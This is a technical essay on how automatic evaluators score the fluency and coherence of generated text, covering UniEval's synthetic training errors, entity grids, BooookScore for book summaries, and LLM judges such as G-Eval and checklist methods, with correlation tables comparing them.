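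UniEval is also trained on passages of several sentences, although it later scores summaries one sentence at a time. The script damages one span in a three-sentence passage, and an example summary in the paper has the same form. Its first sentence contains the phrase "at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College", its second is flawless, and the correct answer for the whole summary is "No". The model therefore learns to reject a passage because of a single fault. Training on passages also explains the word "paragraph" in the question. Zhong and colleagues don't report how well the model scores whole summaries, so it is unclear whether splitting them helps.

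The dialogue version has no such mismatch, since it scores the naturalness of a whole reply. Its damaged spans average 3 words, probably because replies are shorter than summaries. In one of the paper's examples, the program copied "the most notable being han solo. the acting" into the middle of the next sentence. The copied words cross a sentence boundary, so they disrupt the order of ideas as well as the grammar. On Topical-Chat, a separate evaluator trained only on naturalness reached a rho of 0.547, against 0.514 for the one trained on all dimensions, so learning the other dimensions seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat here.

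### Errors the rules never make

All three rules reuse the words of the original text in their original forms. They do not produce agreement errors such as "the results was", odd word choices, or translationese, the stiff phrasing of text translated too literally.

CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in UniEval's first training stage, fills part of this gap. Most of its sentences are examples from linguistics books and articles, and 2,850 of the 9,594 are unacceptable. Some of the errors are subtle, as in a sentence that ends "but only after I had questioned Sally's desire to". Leaving CoLA out lowered fluency's rho by only 0.018. This may understate CoLA's contribution, because older summarisers often repeated words or garbled phrases, and the three rules already imitate those faults. Researchers also use models trained on CoLA alone. *Aligning Language Models for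 Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) lists a CoLA classifier next to SLOR among the reference-free measures of fluency.

There is some evidence that UniEval detects kinds of errors that its training rules do not produce. He et al. damaged human-written summaries by removing articles or prepositions, or by putting verbs in their base form, as in "She go to the office". They do not list UniEval among the evaluators that failed these tests. But an evaluator passes if its average score falls even slightly as the damage increases. The results also don't show whether any sensitivity to these errors comes from CoLA or from what T5 had already learned about English.

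UniEval can also miss repetition, one of the three faults that its rules put into the training data. When He and colleagues submitted the text "Answer: Yes Yes Yes Yes" as a summary, it scored 0.887 for fluency, only slightly below the 0.919 average for human-written summaries. The word "Yes" in the input probably made the model more likely to answer "Yes".

It is also uncertain how much repetition matters to human raters. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), neither the human annotators nor GPT-3.5 followed the instruction to count redundant information against fluency, though wrong verb forms clearly lowered GPT-3.5's ratings of fluency and grammaticality. A phrase pasted into the middle of a sentence is harder to overlook than a repeated statement, so the finding about redundancy may not apply to all of UniEval's damaged texts. Still, about a third of the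 damaged texts used to train UniEval are examples of repetition, which raters may tolerate, and none are examples of wrong verb forms.

One remedy is to base the rules on errors that people make. *DaLA* (2025) does this for Danish, with 14 corruption rules based on common mistakes. A similar set for English could easily include agreement errors, but odd word choice and translationese would be harder to imitate, because whether a word sounds odd depends on the rest of the sentence. Stricter rules could also teach an evaluator to penalise dialect or deliberate sentence fragments.

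### How many errors are left to find

In 2022, UniEval's fluency scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.449 with SummEval's human ratings. The repository also lists a Pearson correlation of 0.606 for the same scores. The human ratings are mostly near the top of the scale, so the difference may mean that UniEval separates a few badly broken summaries from the rest but ranks the fluent ones less accurately.

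Ranking fluent texts matters more now than it did when researchers collected these datasets. The four systems that Kann and colleagues studied averaged between 1.30 and 2.22 out of 3 for fluency, so errors were common. BART, one of the best systems in SummEval, already averaged 4.90 out of 5. Its successors have little room to improve on that scale, and an evaluator trained to recognise scrambled words may find few errors in their English.

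Recent rating scales make finer distinctions among the most fluent texts. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a language model rates fluency from 0 to 4, and a grammatical text can still get only 3 if it lacks a native speaker's style, as in the scale's example, "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation". None of UniEval's rules creates a difference like that. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has a language model compare two texts and choose the more fluent one or declare a tie. Under its instructions, a casual tone and deliberate formatting do not count as faults. A direct comparison may reveal small differences that separate ratings would miss, but it does not measure how fluent either text is on its own.

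These scales suggest that grammatical errors are no longer the main difference between good English outputs, but they don't show how common such errors still are. Error counts for current models would show this, but they seem to be rare. In languages with little training text, researchers still allow for much worse output. For *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers rated 810 generated texts in each language from 1 to 5, where 1 means largely unintelligible or in the wrong language. UniEval's fluency training is entirely in English, so it offers no tested way to score these texts.

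## Scoring coherence over a whole passage

UniEval can average fluency scores across sentences because a sentence is usually as grammatical in one passage as in another. Coherence, however, depends on the surrounding sentences. "It cost £40 million" makes sense after a sentence about a new bridge, but little sense as the opening of a summary. An average of separate sentence scores also ignores order, so a story would get the same score if its sentences were reversed.

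Scoring neighbouring pairs solves part of the problem. Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), describe a method of this kind that Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer published in 1998. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words of similar meaning, and each sentence as the average of its word vectors. It then averages the similarity of each sentence to the next:

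coherence = (cos(S₁, S₂) + cos(S₂, S₃) + … + cos(Sₙ₋₁, Sₙ)) ÷ (n − 1)

Comparing adjacent sentences by cosine similarity penalises a sudden change of subject. But the cosine of two sentences is the same in either order, so reversing the order of a text's sentences doesn't change its score.

### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata's own method keeps track of who and what a text mentions. It builds a table, the entity grid, with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person, thing or idea). Each cell records whether the entity is the subject of that sentence (S), its object (O), present in some other role (X) or absent (–). Their example is a six-sentence text about the antitrust trial of Microsoft. These are four of its fifteen columns:

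| Sentence | Microsoft | Trial | Evidence | Netscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – |
| 2 | O | – | – | – |
| 3 | S | – | O | O |
| 4 | S | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | S | X | – | – |

Barzilay and Lapata expect a coherent text to have a few well-filled columns, often with the entity as subject or object, and many nearly empty ones. The program turns the grid into numbers by counting each kind of step from one sentence to the next within each column. Fifteen columns with five steps each make 75 steps. An entity goes from subject to absent in six of them, a share of 6/75 = 0.08. The four symbols allow sixteen kinds of step, and their shares form a numerical profile of the text. The experiments also used sequences of three sentences.

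The profile contains no information about what the sentences mean. In the Kane summary, the subjects of the three sentences are "Harry Kane", "The Spurs striker" and "The Tottenham striker". A program that recognises these as one person would fill Kane's column with S, S, S, which is perfectly consistent, but experts gave the summary the lowest possible mark for coherence.

### The shuffle task

A profile becomes a score only when a model has learned which profiles go with coherent texts. Instead of human ratings, the shuffle task relies on the assumption that an article's original sentence order is better than a random one. Take this invented passage:

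> A fire broke out in a warehouse in Leeds. Firefighters put it out within an hour. They found no one inside.

One shuffled version begins "They found no one inside" and only then mentions the fire. The model learns a weight for each number in the profile so that the weighted sum is higher for the original than for the shuffled version.

Barzilay and Lapata trained one model on 100 news articles about earthquakes and another on 100 official reports of aviation accidents, with up to 20 shuffled versions of each text. They then tested each model on about 2,000 new pairs of the same kind of text, counting how often it preferred the original to the shuffled version. Random guessing would pick the original 50% of the time.

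| Method | Earthquakes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Full entity grid | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Grid recording only whether a noun is present | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| Similarity of neighbouring sentences | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Full grid, trained on the other kind of text | 69.7% | 67.0% |

The full grid does best here, but the simple similarity score comes within 3 to 6 points of it. Accuracy falls by about 20 points when the model is trained on one kind of report and tested on the other, so it must have learned some features specific to earthquake or accident reports rather than coherence in general. Training on a mixture of both recovered most of the lost accuracy.

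The test also doesn't account for pronouns that come before the nouns they refer to, which readers would notice at once. Programs that work out what a pronoun refers to perform close to chance on shuffled text, so Barzilay and Lapata ran theirs on the original text and then shuffled the sentences. In the fire example, the grid would record "They" as the firefighters even in the version that opens with that word.

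Barzilay and Lapata acknowledge that shuffled articles only partly reproduce the faults of machine-written text, such as sentences taken out of context or on unrelated themes. Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, found that entity grids suit SummEval badly because its sentences share few entities. Most models trained on shuffled text also did poorly there. The best of the exceptions learned to classify each text separately.

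### UniEval's sentence replacement

UniEval reads the whole summary at once, together with the article, and answers the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its training damages summaries in a different way from the shuffle task. For each intact summary, Zhong and colleagues look up similar summaries with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They then take a random sentence from a similar summary and put it in place of a sentence in the intact one. An invented example:

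| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Intact | The mayor opened a new bridge in Leeds on Monday. It cost £40 million. Engineers expect it to halve journey times. |
| Damaged | The mayor opened a new bridge in Leeds on Monday. Protesters blocked the old bridge in York for six hours. Engineers expect it to halve journey times. |

The search makes the task harder. A sentence from a random article, such as one about tennis, would be easy to spot by its topic, but a sentence about another bridge shares much of the vocabulary. However, two similar texts may cover the same event, and the new sentence may then fit well even though the training label is still "No". Zhong and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

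These examples teach the model to notice a sentence that doesn't belong. The model can compare the sentence with its neighbours or check it against the article, and checking the article may be much easier. In the script that Zhong released, the intact texts are the first three sentences of articles, and the article supplied with each text still contains those sentences word for word. A damaged text normally has one sentence that isn't in the article. A model could therefore get nearly every answer right by looking for that sentence, without considering how the sentences connect. Even when the intact texts are reference summaries, a model could usually find the unsupported sentence by checking the article.

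Checking a summary against its article is similar to judging relevance. An evaluator trained only on relevance predicted SummEval's coherence ratings almost as well as the one trained on coherence (0.543 against 0.546).

The replacements contain no direct examples of several other faults:

- **Wrong order.** The remaining sentences keep their places, so the model never sees the right sentences in the wrong order. If a summary reports a verdict before the arrest, every sentence in it still belongs.
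- **Missing links.** Each replacement removes a sentence that the others may have needed, but it always adds a foreign one as well.
- **Unclear pronouns.** In the damaged bridge example, "it" now seems to refer to the old bridge in York. Such accidents are probably common, but the foreign sentence is a more reliable clue, so the model has little reason to learn from the pronoun.

T5 may have learned something about sentence order and pronouns before Zhong and colleagues trained it as an evaluator. Running UniEval on summaries with shuffled sentences would be an easy way to check, but their paper doesn't report such a test.

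### Opening sentences and replies

The opening-sentence task in UniEval's first training stage is a variant of next-sentence prediction, an older task in which a model decides whether one sentence followed another. Here the model answers the question "Is this sentence the coherent first sentence of the document?" One of the paper's examples pairs a sentence about Diego Maradona's views on an England defeat with an article about mortars containing white phosphorus, and the answer is "No".

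Zhong and colleagues chose this task because the first sentences of a news article tend to carry its main points. Leaving the task out lowered the coherence evaluator's rho on SummEval from 0.546 to 0.498, more than leaving out any other first-stage task did.

It is unclear whether the gain comes from learning sentence order, as the task's name suggests. The wrong candidates come from randomly chosen articles, so the model can usually find the answer by topic and never has to choose between the first and fourth sentences of the same article. This makes the task similar to sentence replacement. Its 60,000 examples are twice as many as the coherence stage has, and they come from the same collection of CNN and Daily Mail news as the articles in SummEval. The improvement may simply reflect more practice at spotting sentences that don't belong in this kind of news.

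Dialogue training uses a simpler form of the same idea. The intact example is the real next reply, and the damaged one is a reply chosen at random from another conversation. In one of the paper's conversations, about what companies pay to put their logos on basketball shirts, the coherent reply remarks on how much money that is. A reply from a chat about films would obviously not fit. Random selection will rarely produce subtler errors, such as a reply that contradicts the previous speaker or answers a question nobody asked. Even so, UniEval's coherence scores on Topical-Chat correlated with human ratings at a rho of 0.613, compared with 0.377 for USR, perhaps because many of the incoherent replies there were off topic.

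### Three summaries of one article

The repository's three summaries of the Townsend article show how the coherence score behaves on real output. The article reports that Paul Merson mocked Andros Townsend on Twitter for coming on with seven minutes left in Tottenham's draw with Burnley. Merson had earlier criticised Townsend's selection for England, and Townsend had responded after scoring against Italy.

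| Summary | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The first summary wrongly identifies Merson as the substitute, states that Townsend scored "the tottenham midfielder", and ends with an invitation to click for news of Arsenal, a different club.

The second and third summaries are almost equal in fluency and consistency, so their difference in coherence is more informative. The second has three clean sentences: Merson has restarted the row, the midfielder came on late against Burnley, and Townsend scores for England against Italy. It doesn't connect the England goal to the row, so a reader could take the last sentence for a separate news item. The third summary presents the goal as the moment when Townsend "hit back at merson", and it joins the row to the late substitution with the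 word "after".

The second summary resembles UniEval's damaged training texts because it reads like a report of one match with a sentence inserted from another. Yet its sentences, like those of the third, come almost word for word from the article, so its lower score can't be due to a sentence that the article lacks. That is some evidence that the score also depends on how the sentences fit together. But the third summary has another advantage, since it begins with the article's complete first sentence, as the intact texts in the released script do.

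A human rater might disagree with the score of 0.88, because the third summary reports both the substitution and the goalless draw twice ("seven minutes remaining" and "the 83rd minute" are the same moment). The repository gives no human ratings for these three summaries, so they illustrate the scores but don't show that the scores are right.

In 2022, UniEval's coherence scores correlated with SummEval's coherence ratings at a rho of 0.575, its best result on the four dimensions. That is high for a model trained on only one kind of incoherence, probably because summarisers from 2017 to 2019 often made that kind of mistake. The Kane summary and the second Townsend summary both contain it. Newer systems make other mistakes, especially in longer texts.

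### Past the input limit

UniEval cuts its input at 1,024 tokens by default, without an error message. This removes only the ending of a long news article, but nearly all of a book. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied machine-written summaries of 100 recently published books that averaged 190,000 tokens each. GPT-4's summaries in one set-up averaged 779 tokens, which would leave UniEval room for about 230 tokens of the book, or roughly 0.1%. A summary of 1,200 tokens, the maximum in another set-up, would itself be cut short. Users can raise the limit, but UniEval was trained only on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens.

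Another option is to cut a long text into short windows, score each one and average the results. This brings back the original problem on a larger scale, because if the last page contradicts the first, no window contains both statements.

Comparing the text with a reference doesn't help much either. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) shuffled all the sentences in machine-written book summaries, and in another test repeated some of the text. Neither change lowered ROUGE or BERTScore. They also built a text from the 200 most frequent word pairs in the summaries, such as "of the" and "then he", and it scored about as well on ROUGE as the real summaries.

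### Counting points of confusion

Chang and colleagues first found out what confuses readers. At the time, GPT-4 could take in only 8,000 tokens at once, so they split each book into chunks and summarised it in two ways. Hierarchical merging summarises each chunk separately, then merges the summaries level by level until one is left. Incremental updating goes through the book in order and revises a running summary after each chunk.

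Four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries without the books. They highlighted each confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They made 1,193 annotations, 840 for incremental updating and 353 for hierarchical merging. The researchers sorted the annotations into eight types. The last two columns give the number of errors per 100 sentences.

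| Error | What confuses the reader | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The summary repeats itself | 2.12 | 1.18 |
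| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | The summary contradicts itself | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The wording is faulty or ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The three kinds of omission account for about 65% of the errors in incremental summaries and 57% in hierarchical ones. These errors are missing links, which appear in UniEval's training data only as a side effect. UniEval is trained to detect a sentence from another text, an error that has no category of its own here, though discontinuity and salience come closest. The error types in SNaC, which Goyal, Li and Durrett designed around older summarisers, don't include causal omission or salience.

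BooookScore, the evaluator that Chang and colleagues built from these findings, gives GPT-4 the definitions of the eight errors and two example summaries with 42 annotations. It then goes through the new summary sentence by sentence. For each sentence, GPT-4 either replies "No confusion" or names an error and asks a question about it. The score is the share of sentences without an error:

BooookScore = sentences marked "No confusion" ÷ all sentences

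A summary of 40 sentences with five confusing ones gets 35/40 = 87.5%. This score is an average over sentences, but GPT-4 sees the whole summary each time it judges one, which avoids the problem with averaging fluency scores. The many calls make the method slow and expensive. Chang and colleagues also tried asking about the whole summary at once, but GPT-4 then raised too many trivial questions, and its judgments agreed poorly with people's.

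To check the evaluator, the proofreaders reviewed errors that GPT-4 and people had marked in summaries the proofreaders had not annotated themselves. They accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's marks and 79.7% of the human ones. The overall scores also matched closely. Incremental summaries scored 82.1% from human annotations and 82.4% from GPT-4's, and hierarchical summaries scored 89.4% and 90.8%. The types of error matched less closely, because GPT-4 marked more omissions than people did and fewer duplications and language errors. Nobody had a complete list of errors, so the check couldn't measure how many GPT-4 missed.

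These are the scores of five models, in per cent, with chunks of 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 72.4 | Could not do the task |

Claude 2's incremental score rose from 78.6% to 90.9% when it received chunks of 88,000 tokens, so much of the incoherence must have come from repeated updating and compressing. All five models are far behind those of 2026, and their scores don't indicate how coherent a current model's summaries are.

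BooookScore uses neither the book nor a reference, which avoids the problem of input length but limits what the score can detect. With the larger chunks, Claude 2 left out the entire first generation of a family saga, and a summary with such an omission can still read smoothly. The score also gives every confusing sentence the same weight, whether it contains a vague phrase or a contradiction in the plot.

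Readers don't always prefer the more coherent summary. When the proofreaders compared GPT-4's hierarchical and incremental summaries, they preferred the hierarchical one for structure in 59% of cases and the incremental one in 35%. For level of detail, they preferred the incremental one in 83%. Overall, they preferred the hierarchical one in 54% of cases and the incremental one in 44%, and some knowingly gave up coherence for detail.

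The eight error types would need changing for other long texts. Mentioning a mysterious man without explaining who he is is a fault in a plot summary, but it may be deliberate in the first chapter of a novel. An evaluator would have to check whether the novel explains him later. A technical report has no plot, so the error type for details irrelevant to the plot would not apply, but unexplained terms and missing reasons would confuse its readers in much the same way.

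## Later evaluators: prompted language models and lists of questions

BooookScore uses GPT-4 to find confusing sentences. GPT-4 had no special training as an evaluator and works from definitions and examples in its prompt. Researchers call a general-purpose model that rates or compares texts this way an LLM judge. To score a new quality, they write a new prompt instead of training the model. In principle, UniEval could also score new qualities without new training, but this worked only for some of them.

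### Asking for a rating

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a prompt laid out like a rater's form. It describes the task, quotes SummEval's definition of the quality being scored, lists evaluation steps that GPT-4 generated beforehand from that definition, and ends with a blank for the score. For coherence, one step is to check that the summary covers the article's main points and presents them in a clear and logical order. Covering the main points is a matter of relevance, so the generated steps can blur the definition they are based on.

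A model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 usually answers with a whole number, and often with the same one, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible rating by its probability:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

The paper's example is a summary of the Townsend article that wrongly states that Merson came on as a substitute. It appears to be the summary that UniEval scored 0.11 for coherence. G-Eval gives it 2.59 out of 5. For example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.04 for the ratings 1 to 5 would produce that score (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.11 + 5 × 0.04). UniEval's formula is the same calculation with only two possible answers, "Yes" worth 1 and "No" worth 0.

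Users could not see GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each summary and averaged them. This makes the score slightly random. With the probabilities in the example, an average of 20 ratings would typically differ from 2.59 by about 0.2.

These are the values of rho on SummEval, including versions of G-Eval with one part removed:

| Evaluator | Coherence | Fluency | Average of four dimensions |
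|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.449 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.564 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, no description | 0.513 | 0.447 | 0.479 |

With GPT-4, G-Eval leads UniEval by 0.057 on fluency and 0.007 on coherence. Its largest lead is on relevance (0.547 against 0.426). With GPT-3.5, it does worse than UniEval on all four dimensions, although GPT-3.5 is far larger than UniEval's T5 model. Removing the description affects both fluency and coherence more than removing any other part tested.

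The paper also reports a large lead over UniEval on the chatbot replies of Topical-Chat, with an average rho of 0.588 against 0.417. But Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.577 for UniEval on the same data, which would reduce the lead to 0.011. The 0.417 may be a different statistic, since the column headings in G-Eval's table don't match its caption. Compared with Zhong and colleagues' figures for UniEval, G-Eval scores higher on naturalness (0.565 against 0.514) and slightly lower on coherence (0.605 against 0.613).

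### Showing the model scored examples

A prompt can also include scored examples. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 four summaries with their human scores, followed by a fifth summary with the score left blank. Their method, ICE, labels each score with the name of the quality but doesn't define it. For fluency and coherence, the prompt also leaves out the source articles, so the model has only that name, the summaries and the scores to go on.

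Jain and colleagues set aside 64 of SummEval's 1,600 summaries to use as examples and tested on the rest. From these 64, they chose four examples either at random or with one from each quarter of the scale.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.591 | 0.445 |
| ICE, random examples | 0.476 | 0.366 |
| ICE, examples spread over the scale | 0.497 | 0.397 |

ICE scores well below UniEval on both dimensions, though the version with random examples scores higher on consistency (0.486 against 0.433). The correlation for a single dimension also depends on which examples are chosen, varying by up to about 0.07 across three random sets of four. Adding examples improved coherence but not fluency, perhaps because most of the fluency scores are nearly perfect, so a few more examples give the model little new information.

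ICE did better on newer summaries. Jain and colleagues had people rate summaries of 100 news articles, written by GPT-3 and two earlier systems, BRIO and T0. People rated GPT-3 highest on every dimension. ICE ranked the three systems in the same order as people did, while BARTScore ranked GPT-3 last. But ICE's scores were very close together. On coherence, people rated GPT-3 0.70 points above T0 on a five-point scale, while the difference in ICE's scores was equivalent to 0.07 points. On fluency, ICE gave GPT-3 0.994 and BRIO 0.993. ICE's ratings also came from a model in the GPT-3 family, which may have helped GPT-3.

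### How the prompt changes the rating

G-Eval restricts the model to a bare number. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether this is a good idea by giving ChatGPT the same task with different instructions about what to write. The figures are Pearson correlations with SummEval's human ratings:

| What ChatGPT had to write | Coherence | Fluency |
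|---|---|---|
| A number only, with G-Eval's generated steps in the prompt | 0.450 | 0.319 |
| A number only | 0.344 | 0.361 |
| Anything that answers the question | 0.460 | 0.477 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.451 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.635 | 0.479 |

The generated steps improve ratings of coherence but make ratings of fluency worse. Asking for reasons improves both, even when the rating comes first and so cannot depend on the explanation. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model that has to justify its rating chooses one that is easier to justify. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, ChatGPT mostly gave only a number anyway, but its ratings were still better than when the prompt required only a number. Small changes to the instructions can therefore affect a model's ratings in ways that are hard to predict from the wording.

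Prompts that ask for reasons are also more stable. When Chiang and Lee made the sampling less random, the number-only prompt's correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356, while the analysis prompt's fell from 0.635 to 0.589. When they told ChatGPT to act as a human annotator, the correlation fell to 0.308 for the number-only prompt and again to 0.589 for the analysis prompt.

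Chiang and Lee also found a mistake in G-Eval's published fluency prompt. It uses a scale of 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's human raters used 1 to 5, and its criteria differ greatly from theirs. When ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings, probably because the analysis kept the model close to the wrong criteria. If G-Eval's fluency result of 0.506 came from this prompt, a corrected one might do better. Chiang and Lee also could not exactly reproduce the paper's figures from its released ratings, though the differences for coherence and fluency are small. They obtained a tau of 0.463 for coherence and 0.457 for fluency, compared with the published 0.457 and 0.455.

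The length of the scale seems to matter less than a mismatch with the raters' instructions. *LLM-Eval* (2023) describes a judge that rates chatbot conversations either from 0 to 5, with one decimal place, or from 0 to 100. Over eleven sets of human ratings, the average correlation was 0.378 for the short scale and 0.376 for the long one. Individual results differed between the two scales by up to 0.043.

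The direction of the scale matters more. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow the descriptions attached to the numbers or just treat high numbers as good. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and left the criteria unchanged. Subtracting a reversed rating from 6 converts it back to the normal scale. A judge that rates a summary 4 on the normal scale should rate it 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. If it still rates it 4, the converted rating is 2.

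Judges also vary when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal prompt twice and compared the two kinds of agreement. These are the results for five of the seven judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Same rating when the prompt is repeated | Same rating when the scale is reversed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
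| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

All seven judges' scores were less consistent when the scale was reversed than when the test was repeated with the scale unchanged. The repeat is necessary because some disagreement occurs even without reversal. Gemma and GPT-5.4 had almost the same agreement after reversal, but Gemma was more consistent on the repeat, so the reversal must account for far more of its disagreement than of GPT-5.4's.

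The audit covers coherence, consistency and relevance but not fluency. For six of the seven judges, the effect was largest on coherence or relevance and smallest on consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can check consistency against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence, which leaves more room for habits about numbers to affect the rating. The audit is limited evidence against ordinary ratings, because a scale on which 1 is best is unusual and people might make mistakes with it too. Averaging the normal rating with the converted one improved agreement with human ratings for six of the seven judges, by 0.010 to 0.021 in tau. Some of that gain may come from averaging itself, which produces fewer ties because an average can fall between whole numbers.

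### Splitting one question into many

Other evaluators return to yes/no questions instead of rating scales, but use several for each dimension. DecompEval, by Ke and colleagues, was an early example. To judge the coherence of a three-sentence reply, the program first prompts a model with a question about sentence 1 and records "yes" or "no", whichever is more probable. It then prompts the model about sentence 2, with the first question and answer still in the prompt, and about sentence 3, with both earlier answers. The last question is about the whole reply, and the program applies UniEval's formula to the answer. The recorded answers show which sentences received a "no". But because each answer becomes part of the next prompt, an early mistake can influence all later answers.

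DecompEval did much worse than UniEval on coherence and fluency, but slightly better on consistency (0.455 against 0.446). Asking about one sentence at a time probably suits consistency best, since the evaluator can check each statement against the article separately.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the dimension itself into parts. People choose the parts, because language models tended to mix up dimensions, for example coherence and fluency. For fluency, the parts are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. People then write a few questions for each part, such as whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, and removes questions that overlap or don't fit the definition. The final list has about 25 questions per dimension, and the score is the share answered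 "yes".

This example applies a short, invented checklist for coherence to three versions of the summary about the bridge in Leeds. The first is intact. In the second, the sentence about protesters in York replaces the one about cost, as in UniEval's training. The third has the original sentences in a bad order: "It cost £40 million. Engineers expect it to halve journey times. The mayor opened a new bridge in Leeds on Monday."

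| Question | Intact | Foreign sentence | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the sentences concern the same subject? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the first sentence introduce the subject? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it clear what each pronoun refers to when it appears? | Yes | No | No |
| Does each sentence follow on from the one before? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the summary free of contradictions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
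| **Score** | **5/5 = 1.00** | **2/5 = 0.40** | **2/5 = 0.40** |

The two faulty versions get the same score for different reasons, and the answers show what to fix in each. The checklist also includes questions about wrong order and unclear pronouns, which UniEval's coherence training does not directly target. A judge may still answer these questions incorrectly.

The score depends heavily on which questions are on the list. The third version fails three questions because of a single fault, the order, since those questions overlap. Adding five easy questions that every version passes would raise both faulty versions from 0.40 to 0.70. Scores from different lists therefore aren't comparable.

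Lee and colleagues' own example, on naturalness in dialogue, has a similar problem. Someone mentions a very loud Foo Fighters concert, and the reply is roughly that the speaker has heard about it before and thinks "it was really cool". The reply passes seven of eight questions and scores 0.88, while G-Eval gives it 2 out of 5 and the human raters give it full marks. Almost any short reply would pass some of those seven questions, such as whether it avoids jargon. The question it fails, whether each sentence relates to the topic, is closer to coherence than to naturalness.

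Lee and colleagues compared checklists with G-Eval's prompts on twelve models. These are five of the results on SummEval, as rho averaged over the four dimensions:

| Model | One rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Checklists help most where the single rating does badly, and hardly at all with GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the checklists' advantage may come from finer scores. Lee and colleagues took one rating per summary without probability weighting, so G-Eval had only five possible scores, while 25 questions allow 26. Their table also seems to have some older evaluators in the wrong rows. It lists UniEval at 0.39, which is BARTScore's usual result, and MoverScore at 0.47, which is UniEval's usual result. If UniEval is put at 0.47, the best checklist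 result leads it by about 0.08, not 0.16.

Checklists improved agreement between models much more than agreement with people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 across the twelve models on SummEval, and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest. Results therefore depend less on the choice of model. But models can agree with each other and still measure something slightly different from the original ratings. When three people filled in the checklists for 20 summaries, their scores correlated with SummEval's human ratings (rho = 0.69), so even human answers only partly reproduced those ratings.

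BinEval also generates its questions automatically. In *Ask, Don't Judge*, Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the task description into a list of requirements, then write yes/no questions for each requirement. A judge answers each question independently, whereas CheckEval puts many questions in one prompt. NotesByLex's blog post about the paper, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, reports that BinEval with Claude averages 0.563 on SummEval and has the best results on coherence, fluency and consistency, while G-Eval with GPT-4 does better on relevance.

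That comparison sets a newer model against GPT-4 from 2023, so it doesn't show how much the questions contribute. A comparison using the open model gpt-oss is more informative, and BinEval beat G-Eval there too. Scores from UniEval's single-question method had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency. The trained UniEval does far better, so the method probably failed because it was used with a model without that training. If such a model answers "yes" to nearly every readable summary, its answers can't rank them.

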